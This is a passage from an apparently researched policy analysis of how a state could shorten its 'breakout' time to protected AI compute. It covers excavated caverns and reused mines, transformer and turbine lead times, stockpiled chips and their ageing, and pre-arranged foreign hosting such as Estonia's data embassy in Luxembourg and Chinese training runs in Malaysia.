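Digging is cheap compared with the chips. A 2002 estimate in *Proposal for an Experimental Program in Neutrino Physics and Proton Decay* put the cost of a large chamber in a South Dakota gold mine at $46.60 per ton of rock, including its lining. At that price, 250,000 cubic metres would cost about $35 million, or perhaps $65 million after inflation. A new site would probably cost more, because the mine already had shafts and hoists.

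Hall's figure is much higher, at more than $2,000 per square foot, or twice the cost of building above ground. At that rate, the 13 two-floor halls, with a total area of about 21,000 square metres, would cost about $450 million, excluding power, cooling and servers.

Even the higher figure is under a tenth of what the whole site would cost. Epoch AI estimates $3.5 billion for 92 MW at Narvik, and its *CoreWeave Norway* gives $1.6 billion for 42 MW. Both come to about $38 million per megawatt, which would put a 130 MW site at about $5 billion. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a buried project to cost several hundred billion dollars in total, but that includes the chips for a far larger machine.

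For a company, the delay caused by digging can cost more than the excavation itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a typical 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which helps to explain why few companies build underground. A state that digs years before it needs the space avoids that cost, because it has no customers waiting and no chips losing value in storage.

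### Reusing mines and bunkers

Lefdal is the best example of how much time an old mine saves. Its developers announced the project in 2015 and opened it in 2017. It could offer up to 120,000 square metres in 75 halls, but most of the old caverns are still empty (Oladimeji, 2026). In March 2026 it had 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW under construction, according to 3i Infrastructure, the investment company buying a majority stake. The caverns existed long before the customers and the electricity did, and the owners had to connect the site to a larger power line to raise the available supply from 20 MW to 80 MW.

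Lefdal's plans for two of its levels total 200 MW, more than the 130 MW in the estimate above. But Lefdal is so far a modest precedent for AI. One of its best-known tenants, the Norwegian research supercomputer Olivia, has 304 Nvidia chips and draws 219 kW.

Some mines are less suitable. Asaoka and colleagues leave mines out of their comparison of large caverns because miners dig to extract ore and have different stability requirements. An old mine may have low roofs, narrow tunnels or water, and making it safe for expensive machines could take as long as digging a new space at a better site. Limestone mines are sometimes good candidates. Semafor reports that the storage company Iron Mountain rents out 330,000 square feet (about 31,000 square metres) of data centre space in a limestone mine in Pennsylvania.

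Old bunkers are ready sooner but tend to be small. The cheapest option Hall priced was an existing bunker of about 5,000 square metres, for $45 million. The 13 halls would need four times that floor space, not counting the plant.

Space can also be dug specifically for a data centre, as in Jerusalem, where the technology company Bynet built one under five levels of parking and a 17-storey building. Shachar (2020), in *There's data in them hills*, describes a data centre with four floors and 14,000 square metres of space that can run with no connection to the outside world. Algemeiner's *Oracle Opens First of Two Cloud Data Centers in Israel* (2021) gives an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The data centre has two thirds of the floor area that the 13 halls would need, but Shachar does not give its power capacity. A site for banks and government databases may use far less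 power per square metre than one full of AI chips.

### What remains after the digging

Before any computer equipment arrives, a state can dig the halls and access tunnels, reinforce the rock, drain the site, pour floors and install ventilation. It can also lay the large pipes for cooling water and prepare routes for cables. It installs, connects and tests the racks later.

The time needed to fit out a cavern depends on how much has already been built inside it. Lefdal, which builds each data hall as a separate structure inside the mine, usually needs about 12 months from signing a contract to having the customer's machines in place. In Finland, builders began work on a data centre inside a former paper mill in January 2026 and aim to have it ready for the computer's arrival in spring 2027, according to LUMI, the supercomputing project it will serve. These cases suggest 12 to 15 months for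 an empty shell, so the nine months of fitting out in the worked example assumes that the state has already built floors and laid some of the pipes. Even without that work done, a state with space, power and chips ready would finish before its rival's 18 months were up.

The machines are harder to plan for. When Lefdal opened in 2017, its marketing director told ABB that its water-cooled server containers could run at up to 50 kW, compared with the 7–8 kW that air cooling would normally allow. Lefdal now offers liquid cooling for racks of 300 kW and is designing for 400 kW. Its managers expect 16-tonne units, three metres wide, six metres long and three metres high, within three or four years, and are already planning wider doors and stronger floors.

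A state that fully fitted out a cavern in 2017 would probably have had to replace much of the cooling and electrical equipment by now. The cavern would still be usable if its tunnels were wide enough and the bends gentle enough for the new racks. This favours digging large, plain halls and fitting them out later. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a tenfold increase in chips would make an underground site prohibitively difficult to adapt. That may be right if power and heat also grew tenfold, but newer chips are more efficient, which offsets part of the problem. The Narvik site should get almost four times as much computing power from each megawatt as a site filled with H100s.

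### Ordinary reasons to dig

Countries dig large caverns for many purposes unrelated to AI. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *Norwegian Rock Caverns* (2016) lists hydroelectric plants, transport tunnels, storage and spaces for public use. The examples below come from Asaoka and colleagues, who leave out military sites because information about them is not public.

| Cavern | Purpose | Volume (cubic metres) | Rock above (metres) |
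|---|---|---|---|
| Gjøvik, Norway | Sports stadium | 140,000 | 25–50 |
| Kazunogawa, Japan | Hydroelectric plant | 250,000 | 500 |
| Namikata, Japan | Gas storage | 281,000–317,000 | 150 |
| Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan | Physics experiment | 321,000 | 600 |
| Baihetan, China | Hydroelectric plant | 1,300,000 | 260–330 |

By volume alone, all but the stadium could hold the 130 MW site, and the stadium could hold a smaller site with newer chips. Some would be easier to convert than others. A gas store does not need floors, ventilation or wide doors. A stadium already has ventilation and several exits, but little rock overhead. A hydroelectric plant has a grid connection, plenty of cold water and tunnels wide enough for turbines, so a spare hall beside one would have most of what a data centre needs.

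Companies also have a commercial reason to build data centres underground. DCD describes underground data centres as popular with developers in Israel, who want to keep services running through conflict. Drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, which gives companies elsewhere in the region the same reason. A data centre buried for this purpose would need enough power and the right chips, but no conversion.

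## Spare power capacity and stockpiled chips

A finished cavern needs electricity and chips before it can run AI. In the worked example, securing power takes 30 months and buying chips takes 12. Both times depend on markets that have changed greatly since 2021, and on whether the state is willing to take power and chips from others.

### Surplus on the grid

A state can hold power in reserve in several ways. Its power stations may be able to produce more than the country uses. It may own generators and transformers that it has not yet connected. It may also have finished buildings with live power lines and working cooling but no AI chips.

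China has much more spare generating capacity than the United States, with roughly three times the total capacity but only about twice the peak demand. Part of the difference is wind and solar power, which produce nothing on a still night, but many Chinese coal plants also run well below their limits. American grid planners usually aim for capacity 15–20% above peak demand, and new data centres are using up that margin in some regions.

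The size of the national surplus hardly matters for a single underground site, though. The 130 MW site from the previous section, for example, would draw about a ten-thousandth of American generating capacity. The surplus matters more for the largest projects. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 GW if past growth continues. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW if they ran at once, including their cooling and other equipment, which is close to New York State's peak demand.

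A national power surplus also doesn't help a site whose lines and transformers can't carry enough of it. The Lefdal mine needed a larger line even though Norway has plentiful hydroelectric power. A new tunnel in a remote mountain can draw no power until it has a high-voltage line, a substation, and transformers to lower the voltage for the equipment inside.

The wait for a grid connection depends on the local grid. If a line with spare capacity runs past the site, connecting takes about as long as getting the transformer. If the local grid is full, the utility has to build new lines, which can take many years in the United States. China's grid companies are state-owned, so the government could probably get a favoured site connected sooner.

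### Transformers and turbines bought ahead

Large transformers took around 50 weeks to arrive in 2021 and 120 weeks on average in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. The firm's *Mind the gap* put the average at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and at 143 weeks for the transformers that connect a power station's generators to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine USA cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. These figures are for the American market. Buyers in China probably wait less, because China makes large numbers of its own transformers.

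A spare transformer in a warehouse would therefore have saved an American buyer less than a year in 2021, and would save two and a half to four years now. That increase required no action from the owner. The purchase would not have wasted money either, since Power Magazine reports that power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019. Unlike an AI chip, a well-kept transformer does the same work after ten years in storage.

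A site without a usable line could generate its own electricity, but gas turbines take even longer to arrive. A Mitsubishi Power executive said that delivery times had stretched to five years (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova is now scheduling deliveries for 2031. In one quarter the company shipped 3 GW of turbines and signed orders and reservations for 20 GW, which brought its total orders and reservations to 116 GW. Delivering them at 3 GW a quarter would take almost ten years, so meeting the 2031 date seems to depend on roughly doubling output. S&P Global reported in June 2026 that Siemens Energy had sold all its production slots until fiscal 2028 and that those for 2029 and 2030 were selling quickly.

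These waits apply to a buyer who joins the back of the queue. Manufacturers also sell reservations, which hold a production slot before the customer places a firm order. At Siemens Energy, customers take six to 12 months on average to turn a reservation into an order. A state could reserve a slot years before it had any declared use for a turbine, then sell the slot or take delivery.

Buyers will also pay extra for faster delivery, and 130 MW is only about a thousandth of GE Vernova's backlog. A government with enough money, or legal power over the manufacturer, could probably get a few machines early. Three or four aeroderivative turbines, which are smaller machines based on jet engines, would power the site. GE Vernova's orders in the second quarter of 2026 included 61 of these, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026).

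Generators need fuel, and a mountain with no power line may have no gas pipeline either. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. At 130 MW that comes to about 780 cubic metres a day, or 22 tanker lorries. A month's supply would fill 23,000 cubic metres, nearly a tenth of the space in the excavation estimate. Generators inside the mountain also give off more energy as heat than as electricity, so cooling capacity would have to more than double. Diesel generators would suit a site that needs to run for a few days without the grid. For months of training, the state would want a power line or a gas pipeline, and a rival could attack either one.

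### Connections that already exist

The quickest way to get power may be to take over an existing user's grid connection. Cryptocurrency mines, like AI data centres, draw large, steady loads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an American government count of 137 such mines in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The largest can draw 500 MW. A government could close a mine and run a cable from its substation to a cavern a few kilometres away, using the mine's large transformer instead of having to obtain a new one.

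Aluminium smelters and other heavy industry offer the same opportunity. Switching their power to a hardened site might take about six months, although that is a guess and the time would depend heavily on distance and terrain. A state can prepare for the switch just by digging in a suitable location, without telling the smelter's owner.

A powered shell is a finished data-centre hall that has power and cooling but no chips. Companies end up with these halls when a customer withdraws or the chips arrive late. A powered shell stands above ground, so it does not help a state harden its compute unless a cavern is close enough to use its power. It is much more useful for dispersal, because the state needs only to install the machines.

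Spreading the equivalent of 100,000 H100s over ten halls would take about 13 MW in each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW. Most contain ordinary business servers. A government could order the owners to switch these off, so it would not have to keep any halls empty. Many of these halls were built for racks that give off far less heat than AI racks, so the government would have to space the AI racks widely or add liquid cooling. Choosing halls that already have liquid cooling would save months.

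Dividing the chips makes it harder to use them together in one training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one, which would reduce this disadvantage. If they are right, powered shells could end the exposed posture sooner than any cavern could. Installing stored chips in finished halls should take no longer than the four months that Finke's fastest data centre took to build, provided the rest of the equipment is ready.

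### How many chips there are

The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* add up to about 7.7 million AI chips sold in the first nine months of 2025, or roughly ten million a year. Some chips are much more powerful than others, so Epoch also counts in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for an H100. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

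By that measure, the chips sold in those nine months add up to 9.7 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for the last quarter that add up to another 4.5 million, bringing the year's total to about 14 million. In 2025, the world therefore took less than three days to produce the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has since grown about 2.5 times a year. If that growth continued to the end of 2026, producing the same amount would then take less than a day.

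Much of this hardware has a known owner. Epoch AI attributes 71% of it to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remainder, leaving around a million chips untraced.

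They describe these as numbers of chips, but the figures appear to be H100-equivalents. Their figure for China is close to the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*, which relayed a New York Times report. A million H100-equivalents could be only 400,000 of the latest chips. On either reading, the chips would fill ten sites of the size considered above. Many small companies do not publish what they buy, so a chip without a known owner is not necessarily hidden, but a chip registry would have to account for it.

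Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 50,000 Ascend 910B chips and 150,000 910Cs in each quarter of 2025, together equal to 132,000 H100s. A reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have taken more than two months of Huawei's entire output.

Huawei's 910C also does about half as much work per watt as Nvidia's B200, according to Epoch's figures. China has more spare power than the United States, but its chips are fewer and less efficient. The United States has plenty of chips but is short of power equipment. The preparation that saves the most time is therefore likely to differ between the two countries.

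### Why chips already wait for power

Making a chip takes months, while a new power supply takes years. In its estimates of AI chip components, Epoch AI assumes that the main processor is made about 12 weeks before the finished chip is sold. A company has to order its chips before it knows exactly when its substation will be ready, so if the substation is late, it has to store the chips.

The amount of power involved makes delays likely. At full load, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 would draw about 2.1 GW. Epoch multiplies this by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, so that quarter's chips would need 5.3 GW of new data centre capacity. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of turbines in one quarter of 2026, which would not have been enough.

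Even without such delays, chips take time to go from sale to use. Epoch AI counts a chip as sold when the manufacturer delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Installing the chips in a data centre and starting them up can then take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If the average gap between sale and use was two months, about 2.4 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet in use at any given time in 2025. That was enough for 24 of the 130 MW sites.

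Manufacturers also hold unsold chips, which Epoch's totals leave out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a reported Nvidia inventory of 700,000 H200s in early 2026, when Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million. Epoch counts an H200 as equal to an H100, so this inventory could have filled seven of the underground sites.

A government that can direct companies in an emergency therefore already has a stockpile, without buying any chips. The chips belong to many owners and most of them have buyers waiting, so taking them would cause disputes and compensation claims. These would probably not delay a determined government for long.

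### Storing chips or moving them

A state could also fill its cavern by moving chips from its exposed sites. It would avoid buying chips to stockpile, and the chips it moved might be newer than those it would have had in storage. But the chips cannot work while they are in transit or waiting for technicians to reconnect them.

Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents in exposed sites and wants 100,000 underground. If it moves existing chips, 900,000 keep running until the cavern starts up, and then the total returns to a million. If it uses stockpiled chips instead, the original million keep running, and the total rises to 1.1 million when the cavern starts up. The advantage is modest when the share going underground is this small. But if the state wants half a million underground, moving them halves its computing power for weeks or months, just when it is trying to get ahead. With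 a stockpile, the visible sites keep running as before.

If the rival then destroys every exposed site, the state has the same amount of protected compute whether it used stored chips or moved chips from exposed sites. The stockpile is therefore most useful before an attack, or if no attack comes, because the state gains a protected site without giving up any exposed ones.

### What storage costs

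A stored chip goes on working, but newer chips do more with the same electricity. If performance per watt improves by a factor *g* each year, chips stored for *t* years need *g^t* times as much power as new ones for the same work. With an improvement of 1.6 times a year:

**1.6² = 2.56**

After two years in storage, the chips need about 2.6 times as much power as new ones for the same work. A site that would need 50 MW with new chips would need 128 MW with the stored ones, plus matching transformers and cooling. A cavern limited to 130 MW would do only 39% as much work with the stored chips as with new ones.

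The figure of 1.6 times a year is an assumption, and the rate seems to vary widely between products. By Epoch's estimates of speed and power, Nvidia's B200 does about 1.5 times as much work per watt as the H100, which went on sale a little over two years earlier. That works out to 1.2 times a year. Google's TPU v7 does 2.8 times as much work per watt as its TPU v5p, which went on sale less than two years earlier, or about 1.8 times a year. The table shows how much power stored chips would need, relative to new ones, at each rate.

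| Years in storage | Improvement of 1.2 times a year | Improvement of 1.6 times a year | Improvement of 1.8 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 5.8 |

Storing chips also costs money, because computing power gets cheaper. Epoch puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 and that of a B200, which does the work of about 2.5 H100s, at $37,000. A state that bought 100,000 H100s and stored them until the B200 came out would have paid $2.5 billion for computing power that by then cost $1.5 billion. It would also have lost any revenue or research the chips could have produced in the meantime. A state already spending about $5 billion on the site could bear a billion-dollar loss, though it would be a large one for a company.

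A state can avoid most of this disadvantage by rotating its stock. Each time new chips arrive, it stores them and installs the oldest stored ones in its exposed data centres. If chips become 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year and none stays in storage for more than six months, the stored chips need at most 1.26 times as much power as new ones for the same work. A company that receives chips steadily and has a few months' backlog to install does this anyway. Rotation works less well for a state that may lose access to foreign chips, since it cannot count on the next delivery.

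Such a state might prefer to store components. Huawei has reportedly stockpiled millions of stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The source is WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a commercial briefing that relies partly on other analysts' work. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so a million stacks would be enough for 125,000 chips, or about 96,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei would still have to make the processors and join them to the memory, which takes months, but storing memory has the advantage of leaving the design of the rest of the chip open.

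Ageing would affect Plan A's cold storage over a much longer timescale. If chips' energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 a year for ten years, which is a long time for such a trend to last, chips stored at the start would need 110 times as much power as new ones to do the same work. The stored chips could still restore the earlier balance between countries, since both sides' chips would have aged, but a state that secretly held newer chips would have an enormous advantage.

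### The other parts a stockpile needs

Chips cannot train a model without servers, power supplies, network switches and cables to link the servers, and cooling units that fit the racks. Some of this equipment is sold already assembled. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack in which 72 chips are already connected to one another. A state that stores complete racks therefore has part of the network, but it still needs switches and optical cables to join the racks.

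These parts have to match. A cooling unit for air-cooled servers won't work with a liquid-cooled rack, and a newer rack may need more power than an older hall can supply to one spot. The safest approach is to buy the chips, racks, network and cooling units as one set and store them together. Rotation then means replacing the whole set, and perhaps some of the pipes and electrical connections in the cavern.

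One missing item can cancel much of the time saved by preparing. Switchgear, the equipment that controls the current and isolates faults, took an average of 44 weeks (about ten months) to arrive in Wood Mackenzie's 2025 figures. Suppose a state has its cavern, transformers and chips ready but forgot to order switchgear. If the nine months of fitting out cannot start until the switchgear arrives, breakout takes 19 months instead of nine, which is one month longer than the rival in the worked example needs to respond. The state could avoid being late by using switchgear from an existing site, or by installing most of the racks while it waited.

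The site also needs spare parts, because faults are frequent in a large training run and some require a new chip or power supply. A surface data centre can order replacements, but an underground site under attack may get no deliveries for months, so its operators would need to store enough spare chips and other parts to cover the failures. Moving chips from an exposed site would not provide these spares unless the state moved the repair stock too.

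### How the 30 and 12 months hold up

The 30-month figure for power is close to the average wait for a large transformer in the United States, so it is reasonable for an ordinary buyer with a power line nearby. It is too short for a buyer at the back of the queue for turbines, and much too long for a government that can take over a smelter's grid connection.

The 12-month figure for chips looks too high for the United States, where the government could probably collect enough from inventories and deliveries within about three months. It may be too low for a country that depends on imports and faces export controls.

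The table applies the earlier formula to these cases, with nine months for fitting out. All figures are in months.

| Case | Wait for power | Wait for chips | Breakout time with only the cavern ready | Breakout time with cavern and power ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30 | 12 | 39 | 21 |
| Transformer at the longest reported wait | 48 | 12 | 57 | 21 |
| New gas turbine | 60 | 12 | 69 | 21 |
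| Existing connection | 6 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| Ordinary connection, chips from inventories | 30 | 3 | 39 | 12 |
| Existing connection, chips from inventories | 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |

If getting power takes 48 or 60 months, it replaces digging as the slowest step. A state with nothing ready would then save no time by digging early, because the cavern would be finished before the electricity arrived. Its first useful preparation would be to obtain a transformer or reserve a turbine.

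In the worked example, buying the chips in advance brought breakout time below the rival's 18 months. If the state can collect chips in three months, it can get below 18 months without a stockpile. Breakout takes 12 months once the cavern and power are ready, and a stockpile would save only three of them. A ban on storing chips might therefore achieve very little for the United States. But if a country would need two years to obtain the chips, the same stockpile would cut its breakout time from 33 months to nine.

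The last row is the most worrying for a rival, because the state has prepared only a cavern. It could get protected compute running in 15 months by taking over a nearby power connection and using chips that companies had already bought. This estimate assumes six months for the cable, which is a guess, and nine months for fitting out. If fitting out took 12 months, as it usually does at Lefdal, breakout would take 18 months, as long as the rival needs to respond.

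## Foreign hosting agreed in advance

The quickest breakout in the worked example takes four months and uses a data centre in a friendly country. The state builds nothing and only has to arrange the right to use the existing facility. Its preparations, none of which satellites can photograph, can include reserving capacity by contract, obtaining a legal promise that the host will not enter or seize the machines, leasing fast network links, and keeping copies of its models and data abroad.

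### What a foreign building protects against

A hosted data centre is usually an ordinary above-ground building, which a missile would destroy as easily as one at home. Moving compute abroad protects a state in other ways.

Distance puts the machines out of reach of an invading army and short-range weapons. This matters to a small country with a hostile neighbour, but much less between the United States and China, whose missiles can reach most of the world. Plan A even places data centres in third countries to make them easier to hit.

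Dispersal works very well for data because a copy costs little and is as good as the original. But a state that wants to run its AI in three countries has to rent enough chips in each.

Foreign hosting probably protects compute mainly through the political consequences of striking a third country. An attacker would kill people in a state outside the conflict and might bring that state's allies into the war. How far this deters an attack depends on what the attacker would gain. Few governments would bomb a neutral country to destroy a land register, but a government might accept much worse consequences to stop a hosted training run that it expected to give its rival control of superintelligence. Nobody has tested this for AI, so the experience of states that host each other's records may make foreign hosting look safer than it is.

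### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another government's records under that government's control. Estonia, which borders Russia, agreed the first with Luxembourg. *Projet de loi portant approbation* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), the bill that put the treaty before Luxembourg's parliament, contains its terms:

- No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in an emergency such as a fire.
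- Luxembourg may not search or requisition the premises, and Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process.
- Estonia may encrypt its communications and send them by diplomatic courier, and the protection extends to data storage devices.
- Either country may end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice.

Estonia wanted a treaty because it was unclear whether the Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, also covers servers. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia did not want to be the first country to test this in court.

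Terms like these would suit a state preparing a breakout. The ban on requisition would keep the host from seizing the machines in a crisis, and the notice period is six times as long as the move takes in the worked example. The rule on entry would also let the state keep a rival's inspectors out, even if the host wanted to admit them. However, Estonia may use the premises only for the agreed purpose, and both governments must agree on the equipment, so Estonia could not secretly fill the room with AI chips.

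The two governments signed a memorandum in November 2016 and the treaty in June 2017, and planned to open the data centre in early 2018. The planned opening was about 15 months after the memorandum, even though the building already existed. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* reports that Luxembourg had state-owned centres certified at the highest level of reliability, while Estonia had none. Negotiation, legislation and installing the equipment probably took most of the time.

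The data embassy is small. Euronews (2019) described it as a room full of servers, and GovInsider reported plans to store ten priority databases there, including those for pensions and identity documents. Estonia can also run its most critical services from Luxembourg, according to e-Estonia, the government's site on its digital services. Storing these databases and running these services takes far less computing power than training AI.

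Gulf states have proposed hosting on a larger scale. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 wants foreign governments to put their data in "digital embassies" in its data centres, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). Saudi Arabia has drafted a law with options ranging from full autonomy for the guest country to arrangements in which Saudi courts would assist foreign ones. It had not enacted the law by January 2026.

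Since Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres in March 2026, companies in the region have begun asking about hosting their services abroad. An Oracle executive said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that customers were now discussing digital embassies, which would let them move a service from Abu Dhabi, for example, to another country. He thought this was already possible for a company with sites around the world, though banks and some other customers would need their regulators' approval.

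### Ukraine's move to foreign clouds

Ukraine moved to foreign hosting much faster than Estonia, with far less agreed beforehand. Ukrainian law required most government data to stay on servers in the country, and parliament changed it only a week before the Russian invasion of February 2022. Amazon already knew some Ukrainian officials because it had been helping organisations there with cybersecurity.

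The Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) recounts that Amazon's Liam Maxwell had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador in London on the day of the invasion. They listed the most important applications on paper. Amazon then sent three Snowballs, its rugged storage devices, from Dublin. Amazon says the devices reached Kraków by Saturday morning, two days after the lunch, and Ukrainian officials took them on to Kyiv by land.

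The full transfer took much longer than two days. The first three Snowballs could carry 240 terabytes if each held 80 terabytes, a capacity that Tom's Hardware gives for the device. Amazon later received more than ten petabytes, over 40 times as much, from 27 ministries, 18 universities and many companies. PrivatBank alone moved 270 applications and the data from 3,500 servers.

Ukraine's digital minister said that Russian missiles "can't destroy the cloud", according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). To destroy the cloud company's buildings, Russia would have had to strike them in countries it was not at war with, and the company could keep further copies of the data elsewhere. However, Ukraine needed only a tiny share of Amazon's ordinary computing capacity, while a state moving its AI would need a large share of the host's best chips.

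### AI training abroad

Chinese companies have trained AI abroad on a large scale since the United States restricted chip exports to China. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in South-East Asia, usually by leasing data centres from non-Chinese owners. The companies went abroad to get better chips rather than to protect against attack, but a state planning a breakout would need the same contracts, networks and skills.

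The best-documented move is by a smaller, unnamed Chinese developer. In March 2025, four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, and the company had rented about 300 servers. Its engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program before the flight, because major changes would be hard to make afterwards. By June they had brought the finished model home.

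The company had used the same data centre the year before through a subsidiary in Singapore. At the data centre's request, it then registered a Malaysian company with local directors, because the two firms thought this might attract less scrutiny. A rival watching for a breakout would have to trace such layers of ownership to learn who was using the chips.

Moving data is a smaller obstacle for AI than for a government. The 80 terabytes that the engineers carried in suitcases would have fitted on one of Amazon's Snowballs, and they brought back only several hundred gigabytes. They used suitcases because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. The transfer would take 74 days at 100 megabits a second, but 18 hours at ten gigabits a second. A state that leases a fast line in advance doesn't need to fly its data out, and one that keeps its data abroad up to date has very little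 left to send.

Computing power is much harder to find. The 300 servers were about 2% of the 12,500 needed for 100,000 H100s. Jones Lang LaSalle, a property company, estimated in 2025 that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together had nearly 2,000 MW of data centres of all kinds. A 130 MW move would need about a fifteenth of that capacity, and only halls with suitable chips and cooling could be used.

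Hosts are building larger blocks of capacity for AI. Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, has announced 50 MW for an unnamed American client, enough for about 15,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the first deployment is targeted for June 2027, eight months after the announcement, and that the project still needs final agreements. A client that signs a hosting contract in advance still has to wait for the chips.

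The cases differ in what the parties had agreed before the move and in how much computing it involved.

| Case | Agreed or done beforehand | Time taken | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia to Luxembourg | Nothing binding before the memorandum | About 15 months from memorandum to planned opening | Ten databases and some critical services |
| Ukraine to foreign clouds | Change in the law; earlier contacts with Amazon | Two days for the first devices to reach Poland; months for most of the data | Over ten petabytes of data, and applications |
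| Chinese developer to Malaysia | Rented servers; an earlier run at the same site | More than eight weeks of preparation before the flight | AI training on about 300 servers |
| American client to Saudi Arabia | Outline deal | Eight months from announcement to planned start | 50 MW of AI computing |

### Refusal, pressure and attack

A foreign host can change its mind, and the state that depends on it may have no remedy except a lawsuit. In a case study, the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation called the attitude of Luxembourg's government the key factor in the success of Estonia's data embassy there. A government that welcomed pension records might be less willing to host a data centre whose presence could provoke a war.

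Outside pressure can close this route quickly, as Chinese companies found in November 2026. Early that month, some were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected new American restrictions, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The US Commerce Department announced the restrictions on 16 November, and they took effect three days later.

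A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence if it uses restricted American chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the underground site considered earlier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together data centres that are linked to share work, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting one large job between them.

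Reserving capacity early did not help, because the rule also covers chips that are already installed and has no exemption for existing customers (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). Data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that some operators had already written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed.

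The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power. A state that relied on foreign hosting to that extent could lose about a quarter of its compute without being attacked, and its rival could end up with the chips. Aolani, a Singapore company whose major customer is ByteDance, now wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027.

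Malaysia is on friendly terms with China and hosts much of this capacity, but CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that its government told data centres to comply with the American rule. The government does not yet know how many data centres the rule affects. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the trade minister said his ministry was still collecting information about Chinese customers. A planned law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. Until that law takes effect, the government's power to refuse foreign customers is weaker than it looks, because it cannot refuse customers it does not know about.

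The Gulf states also depend on American permission. G42 can buy advanced American chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, unless it becomes an American company or the US government extends the arrangement, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). A host with Chinese chips would be less vulnerable to American pressure, but Huawei makes too few for China to equip many large sites abroad.

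A rival can also threaten or attack the host. Iran has done both in the Gulf, and in October 2026 the speaker of its parliament warned governments there not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that Iran considers complicit in attacks on it. The political consequences of attacking a hosted site deter an attacker only if it cares about its relations with the host, and Iran evidently thought the attacks were worth the damage to those relations.

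A treaty like Estonia's protects the guest better than a commercial lease, since it binds the host's government and takes two years to end. It is also much more visible. Luxembourg's parliament published the text and voted on it, whereas the Chinese developer in Malaysia needed only a lease and a local company. A state that wants to keep its preparations secret would therefore probably have to use a commercial lease, which the host can cancel more easily.

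### How realistic four months is

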